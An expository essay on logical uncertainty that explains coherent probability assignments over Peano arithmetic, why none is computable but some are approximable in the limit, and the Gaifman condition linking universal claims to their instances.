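# Approximable probabilities for mathematical statements, and logical induction

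## What it means to give a mathematical statement a probability

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things already known. A person may know a method for computing the decimal digits of π and still not know whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7. More thinking could reduce this uncertainty without any observation of the world. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have looked for ways to express it as probabilities, partly because people and programs often have to act on a guess about the result of a computation that is too large to run.

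*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with the example of a digit far into the decimal expansion of π. Yuan observes that most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10. They would do so even though the digit has a fixed value and nobody has proved that the digits of π occur equally often in the long run. Mathematicians make similar guesses. Before trying any divisors, one may reasonably give a large number N a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10¹⁰⁰.

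Ordinary uncertainty differs from uncertainty about a mathematical statement. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a computer running a program we know. We may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see, and then only looking at the coin will help. Or we may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even and we have not worked it out. In that case we can remove the doubt by calculation alone.

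The consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, is a different kind of example from the digit of π. PA is consistent if no proof from its axioms ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Most mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, but by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, its own axioms are not enough to prove it. A long enough calculation would settle the digit of π. If PA is inconsistent, a search through its proofs would eventually find a contradiction, but if it is consistent, no calculation would settle the question. A probability for PA's consistency, unlike one for the digit, must therefore measure something other than a shortage of computing time.

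### Theories, completions and the classes Π1 and Π2

A theory is a set of axioms. A proof in the theory is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. A program can check whether a given list is a proof. A statement is a theorem if it has a proof, refutable if its negation has one, and undecidable if neither has one.

"PA is consistent" is undecidable in PA under mild assumptions. If PA is consistent, Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of the statement in PA. Ruling out a refutation requires the slightly stronger assumption that PA never proves that a program stops when it in fact runs forever. Anyone who thinks the axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers accepts both assumptions.

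Logicians classify statements by how far they are from a finite calculation. "The 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7" is a claim about one finite calculation. A Π1 statement has the form "for every x, P(x)", where a program can determine whether P(x) holds for any particular x. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is Π1. The consistency of PA is also Π1, because we can number all finite texts and write it as "for every x, text number x is not a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA".

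A Π2 statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that a checkable fact holds". The twin prime conjecture is an example, since it says that for every x there is a y greater than x such that y and y + 2 are both prime. Another example is the claim that a given program stops on every input, which means that for every input x there is a number of steps y after which the program has stopped.

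A single counterexample refutes a Π1 statement, and PA can verify that counterexample. PA therefore refutes every false Π1 statement, so a Π1 statement undecidable in PA must be true. An undecidable Π2 statement, however, can be true or false. A counterexample to a Π2 statement is an x with no suitable y, and confirming one might require checking infinitely many candidates for y.

If a theory leaves a statement undecided, we can add either the statement or its negation as an axiom without creating a contradiction. We can go through a list of all statements in the language and add each one or its negation, keeping the theory consistent at every step. This produces a completion, which is a consistent extension of the theory that settles every statement.

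PA has infinitely many completions. One consists of all the statements that are true of the ordinary natural numbers. Others contain the statement "PA is inconsistent", yet are free of contradiction. Such a completion describes a structure that satisfies all of PA's axioms and has extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and the rest. No ordinary number is the number of a proof of 0 = 1, but one of the extra elements satisfies PA's formal definition of such a number.

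### Coherence

Let P assign to every statement φ in the language of a theory T a number P(φ) between 0 and 1. The assignment is coherent with respect to T if it meets three conditions.

1. If φ is a theorem of T, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If T refutes φ, then P(φ) = 0.
3. If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) treats this as the natural generalisation of consistency from sets of statements to probabilities. The exact list of rules varies by author. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023), which uses the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not", adds the rule that a statement is never more probable than its consequences, and notes that its list is slightly redundant.

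The second condition in the list above follows from the other two. Suppose φ is refutable and τ is any theorem. They cannot both be true, so P(φ or τ) = P(φ) + P(τ). Since "φ or τ" is also a theorem, it and τ both have probability 1. So 1 = P(φ) + 1, and P(φ) must be 0.

The familiar laws follow in the same way. Exactly one of φ and its negation must hold, so their probabilities add to 1. If T proves that φ implies ψ, then φ and "not ψ" exclude each other, so P(φ) + 1 − P(ψ) is the probability of "φ or not ψ" and cannot exceed 1. This gives P(φ) ≤ P(ψ), which is the rule in Hosni and Landes's list, so two statements that T proves equivalent have the same probability.

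These laws constrain the assignment as a whole but rarely fix a single value. Hosni and Landes give the bounds that Maurice Fréchet worked out in 1935. If P(φ) = x and P(ψ) = y, then the probability of "φ and ψ" is at least the larger of 0 and x + y − 1, and at most the smaller of x and y. With x = 0.7 and y = 0.6, it can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on how the two statements are related.

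A coherent assignment over T is equivalent to a probability distribution over the completions of T, where P(φ) is the probability that a completion drawn from the distribution contains φ. The later literature credits this theorem to Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*.

The proof of one direction is short and starts with a distribution over completions, which determines P(φ) as just described. Every completion contains all the theorems, so theorems get probability 1. No completion contains a refutable statement, so refutable statements get probability 0. If φ and ψ exclude each other, no completion contains both, and every completion that contains "φ or ψ" contains one of them, so P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

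The other direction starts with a list of all the statements, φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. A completion answers yes or no to each, so it is an endless path through a tree that forks at every level. Each finite run of answers gets a weight, which is the probability that P assigns to those answers together. For example, "yes to φ₁, no to φ₂" gets P(φ₁ and not φ₂). By the third condition, the weights of the two branches at any fork add up to the weight of the run leading to it. A standard theorem of measure theory then gives exactly one probability distribution over endless paths that matches these weights. Any finite run that contradicts T has weight 0, and there are only countably many such runs, so the paths that begin with one have total probability 0. The remaining paths never contradict T. These are the completions, and they have total probability 1.

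Yuan states the theorem with models in place of completions, a model of T being a mathematical structure in which T's axioms hold. The difference is slight, because each model makes exactly one completion true, and two models with the same completion agree on every statement. The theorem can also be used in practice to construct probabilities for sentences. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* that a standard way to do this is to choose a distribution over models first and then transfer it to the sentences.

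A small example shows how much freedom the theorem leaves. Let C₁ be "PA is consistent" and C₂ be "PA with C₁ added as an axiom is consistent". C₂ implies C₁, so each completion of PA contains both statements, C₁ and the negation of C₂, or the negation of C₁. If these three groups of completions have weights 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, then P(C₁) = 0.95 and P(C₂) = 0.90. Any other three weights that add to 1 would be just as coherent. Coherence requires only that P(C₂) be no higher than P(C₁).

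### Why a coherent assignment has no doubt about the digit

A program that computes the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π stops after finitely many steps and prints a digit d. A full record of the run is a finite text in which each line follows from the one before by the program's rules. PA can express those rules and verify each application of them, so we can rewrite the record as a proof in PA that the program outputs d. "The 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is d" is therefore a theorem of PA, and the first condition gives it probability 1. PA refutes the other nine candidates, so they get probability 0.

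The definition of coherence depends only on whether a proof exists, regardless of its length, whether anyone has found it, or whether anyone could write it down. The natural assignment of 1/10 to each digit is therefore incoherent, even though the ten probabilities add to 1, because one of the ten statements is a theorem and so must have probability 1. A person who does not know which statement is the theorem cannot correct the assignment.

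In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then PA proves this, and so proves that 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. A statement is never more probable than its consequences, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Such a reasoner is certain of every logical consequence of what it accepts, a property philosophers call logical omniscience.

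Bayesian updating also cannot represent the discovery of a proof. The probability of φ after learning θ is P(φ and θ)/P(θ). If θ is a theorem, the denominator is 1 and the numerator is P(φ), so the probability of φ stays the same. Learning an undecidable statement does change probabilities. With the weights above, a reasoner who comes to accept C₁ discards the third group of completions, and the probability of C₂ rises from 0.90 to 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. Yuan likewise says that conditioning can represent someone who starts from PA and then also comes to believe that PA is consistent, but not someone whose opinions shift because she has thought for another hour and proved something.

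The usual argument for coherence, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that a person whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose I will buy or sell, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7. If the digit is a 7, a bookmaker buys a ticket from me and gains ninety cents. If it is not, he sells me one and keeps my ten cents. In both cases my loss follows from PA alone, but the bookmaker has to know the digit to pick the right side, and he is no better placed to compute it than I am. Yuan therefore judges coherence much too strong a demand for a reasoner who is not logically omniscient. That seems right for finite reasoners, though some philosophers still defend omniscience as a standard for ideal ones.

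*Inductive Coherence* treats a coherent assignment as the state a reasoner could reach after thinking forever, having proved everything provable, refuted everything refutable and given consistent probabilities to the rest. No program can compute such a state. All coherent assignments over PA agree on every statement that PA decides, so doubt remains only about undecidable statements. Yuan describes this doubt as uncertainty about which model of PA is the true natural numbers. This is nearly the reverse of ordinary opinion. A coherent assignment leaves no doubt about the digit, which people are unsure of, but it can give any probability from 0 to 1 to the consistency of PA, which most mathematicians are confident of.

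Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, discussed a mathematical case in which a probability of about 1/10 is the natural one to bet on, and conceded that his theory, "in common with most other theories, forces us to reject this judgment". He suggested weakening an axiom so that two propositions need equal probabilities only once "you" have seen that they are equivalent. A theorem would then get probability 1 when you had proved it, and a set of beliefs that led to a contradiction would become unreasonable only when you found the contradiction. Good thought the matter practical as well as academic, since chess players and applied mathematicians constantly rely on claims they have not proved. But his rule doesn't determine what the probability should be before the proof is found, an objection Garrabrant and colleagues raise against later proposals of this kind. They trace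 one answer to Savage (1967), in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability*, which is that a reasoner with nothing better to go on should use the rate at which similar claims are true. For a claim that a far digit of π has a particular value, that rate is about 1/10.

An actual reasoner, then, assigns each statement a series of probabilities over time. The probability for the digit may be 1/10 today and 0 or 1 once the calculation is done, while the probability of PA's consistency may keep changing for years without a proof to settle it. A coherent assignment instead gives each statement a single fixed probability. This raises the questions of whether a program's guesses can converge to a coherent assignment and, if they can, what that implies about the guesses made before convergence.

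## Computable probabilities and probabilities approximable in the limit

A probability may be a real number whose decimal expansion never ends, so a program cannot print it in full and can only output rational numbers close to it. Computability theory distinguishes three ways to approximate such a number, according to what the outputs guarantee about the remaining error.

### Three grades of access

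An assignment P is computable if one program takes any statement φ and any number n and returns a rational number within 2⁻ⁿ of P(φ). For example, setting n to 10 gives an error below one in a thousand. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild uses π to illustrate the same idea for a single number. π is computable because known algorithms give it to any precision, even though its expansion never ends.

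The definition requires one program to work for every statement. Without that requirement, it would rule out very little. If P takes only the values 0 and 1, then for each statement, either the program that prints 0 or the program that prints 1 gives the right value, though it may be hard to know which.

An assignment is approximable from below if a program outputs, for each statement φ, a sequence of guesses that never fall and that converge to P(φ). Each guess is then a lower bound on P(φ), but we may not know how far below P(φ) it is. A number can be approximable from below without being computable. For example, let H be the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over every k for which the kth program in a list of all programs eventually stops. If we run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding 2⁻ᵏ whenever the kth one stops, the sum never falls and converges to H. If H were computable, we could wait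 until the sum was less than 2⁻ᵏ short of H. If the kth program had not stopped by then, it never would, because its term would push the sum above H. We could therefore compute whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do.

The best-known function of this grade is the universal semimeasure used in Solomonoff induction, a method of predicting a sequence of bits that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 and Leonid Levin later made rigorous. Its value for a finite string x is the probability that a universal machine, which reads bits and prints bits, produces output beginning with x when its input comes from random coin tosses. One can approximate this probability from below by simulating more and more inputs for longer and longer. Each input that makes the machine print x adds 2 to the power of minus the input's length, provided no shorter initial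 segment of that input also makes the machine print x. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains both words in the name. The function is universal because, for every other semimeasure that is approximable from below, it is always greater than some fixed fraction of that semimeasure. It is only a semimeasure because the machine may print x and then nothing more, so the values for "x followed by 0" and "x followed by 1" can add up to less than the value for x.

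The weakest grade, approximability, drops the requirement that guesses never fall. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues call P approximable if there is a program M that takes a number n and a statement φ and returns a rational number Mₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, such that Mₙ(φ) converges to P(φ) as n grows, for every φ. The guesses may rise and fall, and convergence may be arbitrarily slow. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of forum posts, counts approximability among the most important properties a coherent assignment can have.

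Every computable assignment is approximable from below, because subtracting the known error from each estimate and keeping the highest result so far gives guesses that never decrease and converge to the probability. Every assignment that is approximable from below is also approximable.

### A guess that is final without anyone knowing it

A program can start by rating a statement φ at 1. At stage n, it checks every string of up to n symbols, and if one of them is a refutation of φ from PA, it permanently changes the rating to 0. Each statement's rating changes at most once, so it converges to 0 if PA refutes the statement and to 1 if not.

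C₁, the statement that PA is consistent, is an example. If C₁ is true, its rating is 1 at every stage, so it is correct from the start. But after a million stages, the program's record for C₁ is the same as its record for a statement whose shortest refutation has a million and one symbols. A search for proofs would eventually show that a theorem's rating of 1 is final, but it can't do this for C₁, which has no proof in PA.

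No program can announce that the rating of 1 is final for all the statements that PA does not refute, and only those. If one could, we could decide whether PA refutes a statement by waiting for either a refutation or an announcement, and this would solve the halting problem. If a program stops, PA refutes the claim that it runs forever, and if it does run forever, PA does not refute the claim, under the same mild assumption that makes C₁ undecidable.

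These ratings converge, which is easy to arrange, but they are not coherent. Neither C₁ nor its negation can be refuted in PA, so both keep the rating 1 forever, although their probabilities should add to 1.

Putnam (1961), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski's*, studied procedures like this for yes-or-no questions. An ordinary decision procedure gives one answer and stops. Putnam allowed a procedure to revise its answer any finite number of times, and did not require a way to tell which revision is the last. He compared using such a procedure to induction in the empirical sciences. Someone who always assumes the latest answer is correct makes finitely many mistakes and ends up with the right answer, but is never sure of having it.

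Putnam also showed that such a procedure can settle exactly the questions that can take both the Π2 form and the reverse form, "there is an x such that for every y a checkable fact holds", which logicians call Σ2. A short argument shows that every question it can settle has both forms. The answers settle on yes exactly when there is a stage after which every answer is yes, which is a Σ2 condition. Since we know that the answers settle one way or the other, this is equivalent to saying that for every stage there is a later one with the answer yes, which is a Π2 condition. Logicians write Δ2 for questions that have both forms, and the same label covers the approximable assignments.

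### The limit lemma

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. By the limit lemma, an assignment is approximable exactly when a program with access to a halting oracle can compute it to within any requested error.

To prove one direction, suppose that the guesses M₁(φ), M₂(φ) and so on converge to P(φ), and that we want P(φ) to within 2⁻ⁿ. For each stage s in turn, we write a program that searches for a later guess more than 2⁻ⁿ away from Mₛ(φ), and use the oracle to find out whether the program ever halts. Because the guesses converge, we eventually reach a stage where it doesn't. All the later guesses then lie within 2⁻ⁿ of Mₛ(φ), and so does their limit.

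For the other direction, suppose that a program computes P with the oracle's help. We can replace the oracle with a substitute that, at stage s, classifies a program as stopping if it stops within s steps and as running forever otherwise. For each requested error, the original computation uses only finitely many of the oracle's answers. The substitute gives those same answers from some stage on, so the estimate eventually stabilises at a value within that error of the true one. A program can merge these estimates into one convergent sequence by outputting, at each stage, the finest estimate that agrees with all the coarser ones within the stated errors.

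For the ratings in the example, we need the oracle only once, to find out whether a program that searches for a refutation of φ ever stops. Without the oracle, we have to keep searching and can only assume that the search will fail.

### Why no coherent assignment over PA is computable

*Inductive Coherence* states that no coherent assignment over PA is computable. In the most recent treatment, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel hoped to find computable probabilities for a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, but did not. They remark that in retrospect their failure is not too surprising, since a function that gives every theorem probability 1 must have some way to determine which sentences are theorems, and no program can do that.

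The remark is not enough for a proof, because a function that gives probability 1 to every statement is computable and gives 1 to all theorems. We also could not recognise theorems by looking for probability 1 in a coherent assignment, since it may give 1 to undecidable statements as well. The proof has to use the rule that probabilities of exclusive statements add. Mercier and colleagues use this rule to turn a computable assignment into a computable completion of PA.

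Suppose that P is coherent over PA and that a program computes it to within any requested error. A completion is an infinite sequence of yes-or-no answers to the listed statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, and P gives each finite run of answers a weight.

The program now builds a path one answer at a time, keeping the weight of the run above 0. The empty run has weight 1. If the current run has weight w, the weights of its two continuations add up to w, so at least one of them is w/2 or more. The program computes both weights to within 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, until one estimate is larger than its error bound. That continuation must have positive weight, so the program takes it. The search ends by the time the error bound falls below w/4, and the program does not need to know w.

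The procedure must take whichever continuation it first confirms has positive weight. It cannot follow a rule such as "answer yes whenever yes has positive weight", because no finite number of estimates near 0 confirms that a weight is exactly 0. Mercier and colleagues describe their construction as a leftmost path. Read literally, that is a rule of this kind, so their argument needs this small repair.

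The resulting path gives an answer to every statement. Every finite run along it has positive weight, and a coherent assignment gives weight 0 to any run that contradicts PA, so none of these runs contradicts PA. A proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many statements, so the whole path is consistent with PA, and the program has computed a completion of PA.

Mercier and colleagues finish by using Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which rules out computable completions of PA. We can also prove this directly. Suppose a program K correctly answers, for every statement, whether a certain completion of PA contains it. A program can use its own text by a standard technique, so we can write a program R that does the following.

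1. R runs K on the statement "R outputs 1".
2. If K's answer is yes, R outputs 0. If K's answer is no, R outputs 1.

Since K always answers, R always stops, and PA can prove what R outputs, just as it can prove the value of a digit of π. If K answers yes, R outputs 0, so PA proves that R does not output 1, and no completion contains the statement "R outputs 1". If K answers no, R outputs 1, so PA proves the statement and every completion contains it. K is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists, and P is not computable.

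The same trick shows that no program can estimate P even very roughly for all statements. Suppose that a program E gives, for every statement, an estimate less than 1/2 away from its probability under P. Let R run E on the statement "R outputs 1", and then output 0 if the estimate is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower. R halts because E does, so PA proves or refutes the statement. If R outputs 0, the true probability is 0 and the estimate is at least 1/2 too high. If R outputs 1, the true probability is 1 and the estimate is more than 1/2 too low. Both cases contradict the assumption about E. A program that answers 1/2 to everything is never wrong by more than 1/2, and no program can guarantee a smaller error for all statements.

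Lopez-Wild argues that norms of rational belief should apply to agents whose thinking a computer program could carry out, and that a rule no such agent can follow is not a norm for real agents. By that standard, coherence over PA isn't a requirement on anyone's beliefs at any given time, although it could still be a requirement on the limit those beliefs approach.

### Lower bounds and error bounds

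Lower semicomputable probabilities, which can be approximated by guesses that never decrease, are an intermediate case between computable probabilities and those approximable in the limit. A coherent assignment of this kind is already computable, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation add to 1, so lower bounds on the negation's probability give upper bounds on the statement's.

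Suppose that a program outputs rising lower bounds Lₙ(φ) that converge to P(φ) for every φ. Since P(φ) = 1 − P(not φ), running the program on both φ and "not φ" also gives upper bounds. At every stage n, P(φ) lies between Lₙ(φ) and 1 − Lₙ(not φ). For instance, if the lower bounds for C₁ and its negation have reached 0.62 and 0.35, then P(C₁) lies between 0.62 and 0.65. The two lower bounds converge to numbers that add to 1, so the gap between the bounds on P(φ) shrinks to 0. The program can therefore run until the gap is smaller than any requested error. P would then be computable, which is impossible for a coherent assignment over PA. Falling upper bounds would make P computable in the same way.

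This argument does not apply to the universal semimeasure, because its values for "x followed by 0" and "x followed by 1" add up to less than its value for x, by an unknown amount. A lower bound on one of them therefore gives no upper bound on the other.

Sterkenburg describes a drawback of this escape. To predict the next bit, Solomonoff induction divides the value for the longer string by the value for the shorter one, and these ratios are approximable only in the limit, not from below. If they were approximable from below, a program could write 1s until the lower bound on the predicted probability of another 1 passed 1/2, then write a 0, and repeat this forever. The lower bound would pass 1/2 each time, because the method's predictions converge to the truth on every sequence that a program can generate, including one that continues with 1s forever. But on the sequence this program generates,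 the method would give a probability above 1/2 to a 1 just before every 0, so its predictions would never converge, which is a contradiction.

Mercier and colleagues' negative result is that no coherent assignment over PA is Σ1-definable, where a Σ1 formula has the form "there is an x such that a checkable fact holds". Informally, they describe a Σ1 function as one whose computed outputs approach its value from below. Their formal definition instead requires a Σ1 formula that defines rational values within 2⁻ⁿ of P(φ) for each n. A program can find these values by searching through candidates, so a Σ1-definable assignment in this sense is just a computable one. The argument from negations rules out the assignments that fit their informal description.

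Suppose the guesses Mₙ(φ) converge to a coherent P, and a second program outputs bounds Bₙ(φ) that shrink to 0 and are never smaller than the distance from Mₙ(φ) to P(φ). We could then compute P(φ) to within any requested error by waiting until Bₙ(φ) drops below that error and outputting Mₙ(φ). But no coherent P is computable, so no program can provide such bounds for every statement.

A program can always give 1 as a correct bound on its error, but the result about rough estimates shows how little it can improve on this. If its correct bounds fell below 1/2 at some stage for every statement, its guesses at those stages would be estimates of the kind that R defeats. So for at least one statement, the bounds stay at 1/2 or more forever.

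We can assume that statement is undecidable, because we can always add a search for proofs and refutations. When the search finds one, coherence fixes the probability at 1 or 0, and we know the error exactly. Some undecidable statements may also have known probabilities, if the designer of the assignment built them in. But a shrinking error bound for all statements at once is impossible.

### Building a coherent assignment with a halting oracle

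The method described earlier, completing PA by adding each statement or its negation in turn, goes back to Adolf Lindenbaum. We can use a halting oracle to choose which to add. For each statement in the list, we write a program that searches for a contradiction from the axioms of PA, the statements added so far and the new statement. We add the new statement if the oracle shows that the search never stops, and its negation otherwise.

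This never creates a contradiction. If the new statement contradicts the existing theory, that theory already proves the statement's negation, so adding the negation doesn't change what can be proved. The result is a completion D of PA. Assigning probability 1 to every statement in D and 0 to every other statement is coherent, because all the weight is on one completion, and the assignment is approximable by the limit lemma. Mercier and colleagues take their construction from Solomon Feferman, who showed in 1960 that PA can define such a completion, although PA cannot prove that the defined set is consistent.

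We can also describe the converging guesses without mentioning an oracle. We list all possible sequences of answers to the first n statements, putting the sequences in dictionary order with yes before no. At stage s, we cross out every sequence that a proof of at most s symbols shows to contradict PA, and our current guess is the first sequence that remains. Crossed-out sequences never return, so the guess only moves forward through the list. There are 2ⁿ sequences and at least one is never crossed out, so the guess changes at most 2ⁿ − 1 times, or 1,023 times for the first ten statements. We therefore know in advance the maximum number of changes, but no program can tell in general whether the guess will change again.

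The completion D is as hard to compute as the halting problem. A set is listable if a program can list its members one by one, as a program can list the theorems of PA. Jockusch and Soare (1972) report a theorem of Dana Scott and Stanley Tennenbaum that some completion of PA is exactly as hard to compute as the halting problem, and that no completion is exactly as hard as a listable set that is easier than the halting problem. D is exactly as hard as a listable set, namely the set of runs that the guess will eventually pass over. Some other approximable completions are easier than the halting problem, so a halting oracle, though always enough to compute an approximable assignment, is sometimes more than is needed.

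Unless an earlier choice already settles C₁, D contains whichever of C₁ and its negation comes first in the list. The order is arbitrary, and either order gives a coherent, approximable assignment. Coherence and approximability together therefore allow an assignment that gives probability 0 to the consistency of PA, as this one does when D contains the negation of C₁.

An assignment with only the values 0 and 1 also leaves no room for learning, because conditioning on a statement of probability 1 changes nothing and conditioning on one of probability 0 is undefined. Mercier and colleagues therefore mix several completions, with weights that add to 1. Their completions differ on added predicates for empirical facts, but the earlier statements C₁ (PA is consistent) and C₂ (PA plus C₁ is consistent) also work. We can run Lindenbaum's construction three times, starting from PA with C₂, PA with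 C₁ and the negation of C₂, and PA with the negation of C₁. By Gödel's second theorem, all three starting points are consistent if we accept that C₂ is true. Giving the completions weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 reproduces the earlier example of a coherent assignment.

The mixture is coherent because it is a distribution over completions. It is approximable because a program can guess at all three completions and add the weights of the guesses that currently contain the statement. The program's estimate of a statement's probability is a sum of some of the three weights, so it can only be 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.90, 0.95 or 1, and it eventually stays at one of these values.

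A finite mixture still gives probability 0 to some undecidable statements. The sequence of consistency claims continues with C₃, the claim that PA with C₂ as an extra axiom is consistent, and so on. The statements "C₁ but not C₂", "C₂ but not C₃" and so on exclude one another, because each consistency claim implies the ones before it. PA refutes none of them, but a completion can contain at most one. A mixture of three completions therefore gives positive probability to at most three of these statements and 0 to the rest.

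An infinite mixture avoids this. For each i, the oracle determines whether φᵢ is consistent with PA. If it is, Lindenbaum's construction starts from PA with φᵢ as an extra axiom, and otherwise it starts from PA alone. The resulting completion gets weight 2⁻ⁱ. Every statement that PA does not refute then has positive probability. This includes the negation of any undecidable statement, so no undecidable statement has probability 1. The completions after the first n have total weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a program with the oracle can compute any probability to within 2⁻ⁿ from the first n completions. By the limit lemma, the mixture is approximable. The weights still depend only on the order of the list. Abram Demski's distribution, which picks statements by running random programs, has a less arbitrary basis. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting beliefs of logical induction are also coherent.

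If a probability assignment is approximable in the limit, so are its conditional probabilities. When P(θ) is positive, dividing the guesses for "φ and θ" by the guesses for θ gives a sequence that converges to the probability of φ given θ. Mercier and colleagues point this out, but they doubt that such a limit is any use to a finite reasoner. They obtain their approximable assignments only after giving up the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of "for every x, F(x)" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that F holds for every number from 0 to n.

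## The Gaifman condition, which ties a universal claim to its instances

A coherent assignment can give probability 1 to F(0), to F(1) and to every later instance of a claim, and still give "for every x, F(x)" a probability below 1. The Gaifman condition rules this out. Haim Gaifman proposed it in 1964, and it requires that for every formula F,

P(for every x, F(x)) = lim P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)) as n → ∞.

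Coherence already implies half of this. The universal claim implies each finite conjunction, so it is never more probable than any of them. Each conjunction also implies the shorter ones, so the probabilities of the conjunctions never rise as n grows, and they converge. The condition adds that their limit is no higher than the probability of the universal claim.

Any gap between the two is the total weight of the completions that contain all of F(0), F(1), F(2), ... but also contain "there is an x for which F(x) fails". In a model of such a completion, the counterexample is one of the extra elements beyond the ordinary numbers. The earlier assignment with weights 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has such a gap. If PA is consistent, each instance of C₁ (that text number n is not a proof of 0 = 1) is a theorem and has probability 1, so the conjunctions also have probability 1. But P(C₁) is 0.95. The remaining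 0.05 is the weight of the completions that contain the negation of C₁, and the Gaifman condition requires that weight to be 0.

The appeal of the condition is easiest to see with evidence about the world. Suppose an agent observes ravens one after another and gives "every raven is black" a probability of 0.2, while its probability that the first n ravens are all black falls towards 0.25 as n grows. After n black ravens, the agent's probability for the universal claim is 0.2 divided by the probability of that run, which rises towards 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 but no higher. Even an agent that had seen every raven, and found them all black, would keep a probability of 0.2 that one of them is not. With the Gaifman condition, the probability of the run falls towards 0.2 instead, so the agent's confidence in the universal claim rises towards 1. Garrabrant and colleagues list generalising well in this way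 among the things that people have wanted from a good reasoner.

To learn a universal claim from its instances, an agent needs both the Gaifman condition and a positive initial probability for the claim. If the agent treats each raven as a fair coin toss, a run of n black ravens has probability 2⁻ⁿ, which falls to 0 as n grows. The claim that all ravens are black must then have probability 0 as well, and no number of black ravens can raise it. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession also gives the claim probability 0, even though an agent using it comes to expect the next raven to be black. After n black ravens, the rule gives the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being black, so the probability that the first n are all black is 1/(n + 1), which also falls to 0.

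### A fixed stock of objects

People who find the condition obvious usually take "everything" to mean everything on one countable list. The fixed-domain assumption makes this exact by admitting only models that have the same objects, each named in the language. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir made this assumption in their 1982 framework for assigning probabilities in rich languages. As Mercier and colleagues describe it, the objects in every model are the natural numbers, and the symbols of arithmetic always have their standard meaning. The models differ only in how they interpret added empirical vocabulary, such as "raven number x is black". All truths of arithmetic therefore get probability 1. Gaifman and Snir wanted probabilities for claims about the world and used arithmetic to help state those claims.

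Mercier and colleagues make a good case for the assumption before rejecting it. Many systems of inductive logic deal with a sequence of individuals, and a typical piece of evidence is that the fiftieth one is a white swan. In that setting, "all swans are white" means that the first swan is white, the second is white and so on. An empiricist may hold that no uncertainty should remain after every observation in the sequence has been made. Someone with more practical aims may accept that the world contains uncountably many things but want a logic only for the countably many we could come across. Statisticians also state the long-run properties of their methods in terms of countable sequences.

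With a fixed domain, "for every x, F(x)" holds in a model exactly when F(0), F(1), F(2) and all the other instances hold there. As n grows, the set of models in which F(0) through F(n) all hold shrinks, and the intersection of these sets is the set of models in which the universal claim holds. A probability distribution over models is countably additive, which means that the probabilities of countably many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. This implies the Gaifman condition: as n grows, the probability that F(0) through F(n) all hold converges to the probability of the universal claim.

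Mercier and colleagues are not quite right that the condition follows from just the fixed domain and the rule that the probabilities of two exclusive statements add. It also requires countable additivity, as a counterexample shows. Let Wₖ be a model in which raven k is not black and all the others are. There are only countably many sentences, so we can choose an increasing sequence of values of k along which every sentence is either true from some point on or false from some point on. We give each sentence probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A sentence that holds in every model gets 1, and exclusive pairs obey the addition rule, because at most one of the two is true from some point on. But "some raven is not black" gets 1, since it holds in every Wₖ, while "one of the first n ravens is not black" gets 0 for every n. Their results about arithmetic do not depend on the mistaken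 claim.

Some philosophers reject countable additivity, arguing that experience is always finite and only finite statements matter in practice. Hutter and colleagues answer that it is usually much easier to prove a result about the limit first and improve on it afterwards. They add that countable additivity can help in finding good probabilities for finite purposes.

### What Hutter and colleagues wanted from it

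Computer systems that reason about uncertain knowledge often start from a set of sentences, each with a probability of being true, and have to answer questions about other sentences. Hutter and colleagues ask what probabilities those other sentences should have. They use higher-order logic, which can quantify over functions and properties as well as objects, because they regard it as the closest formal match to everyday mathematics.

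They list the properties they want. The probabilities should agree with what the system already knows and allow consistent inference, which should become ordinary deduction when all the probabilities are 0 or 1. The system should also be able to reason inductively in the Bayesian way, learn in the limit, and confirm universal hypotheses. They adopt the Gaifman condition to get the last two properties. As the raven example showed, an agent also needs to give a hypothesis a positive starting probability in order to learn it, and for this they use a principle of Antoine Augustin Cournot.

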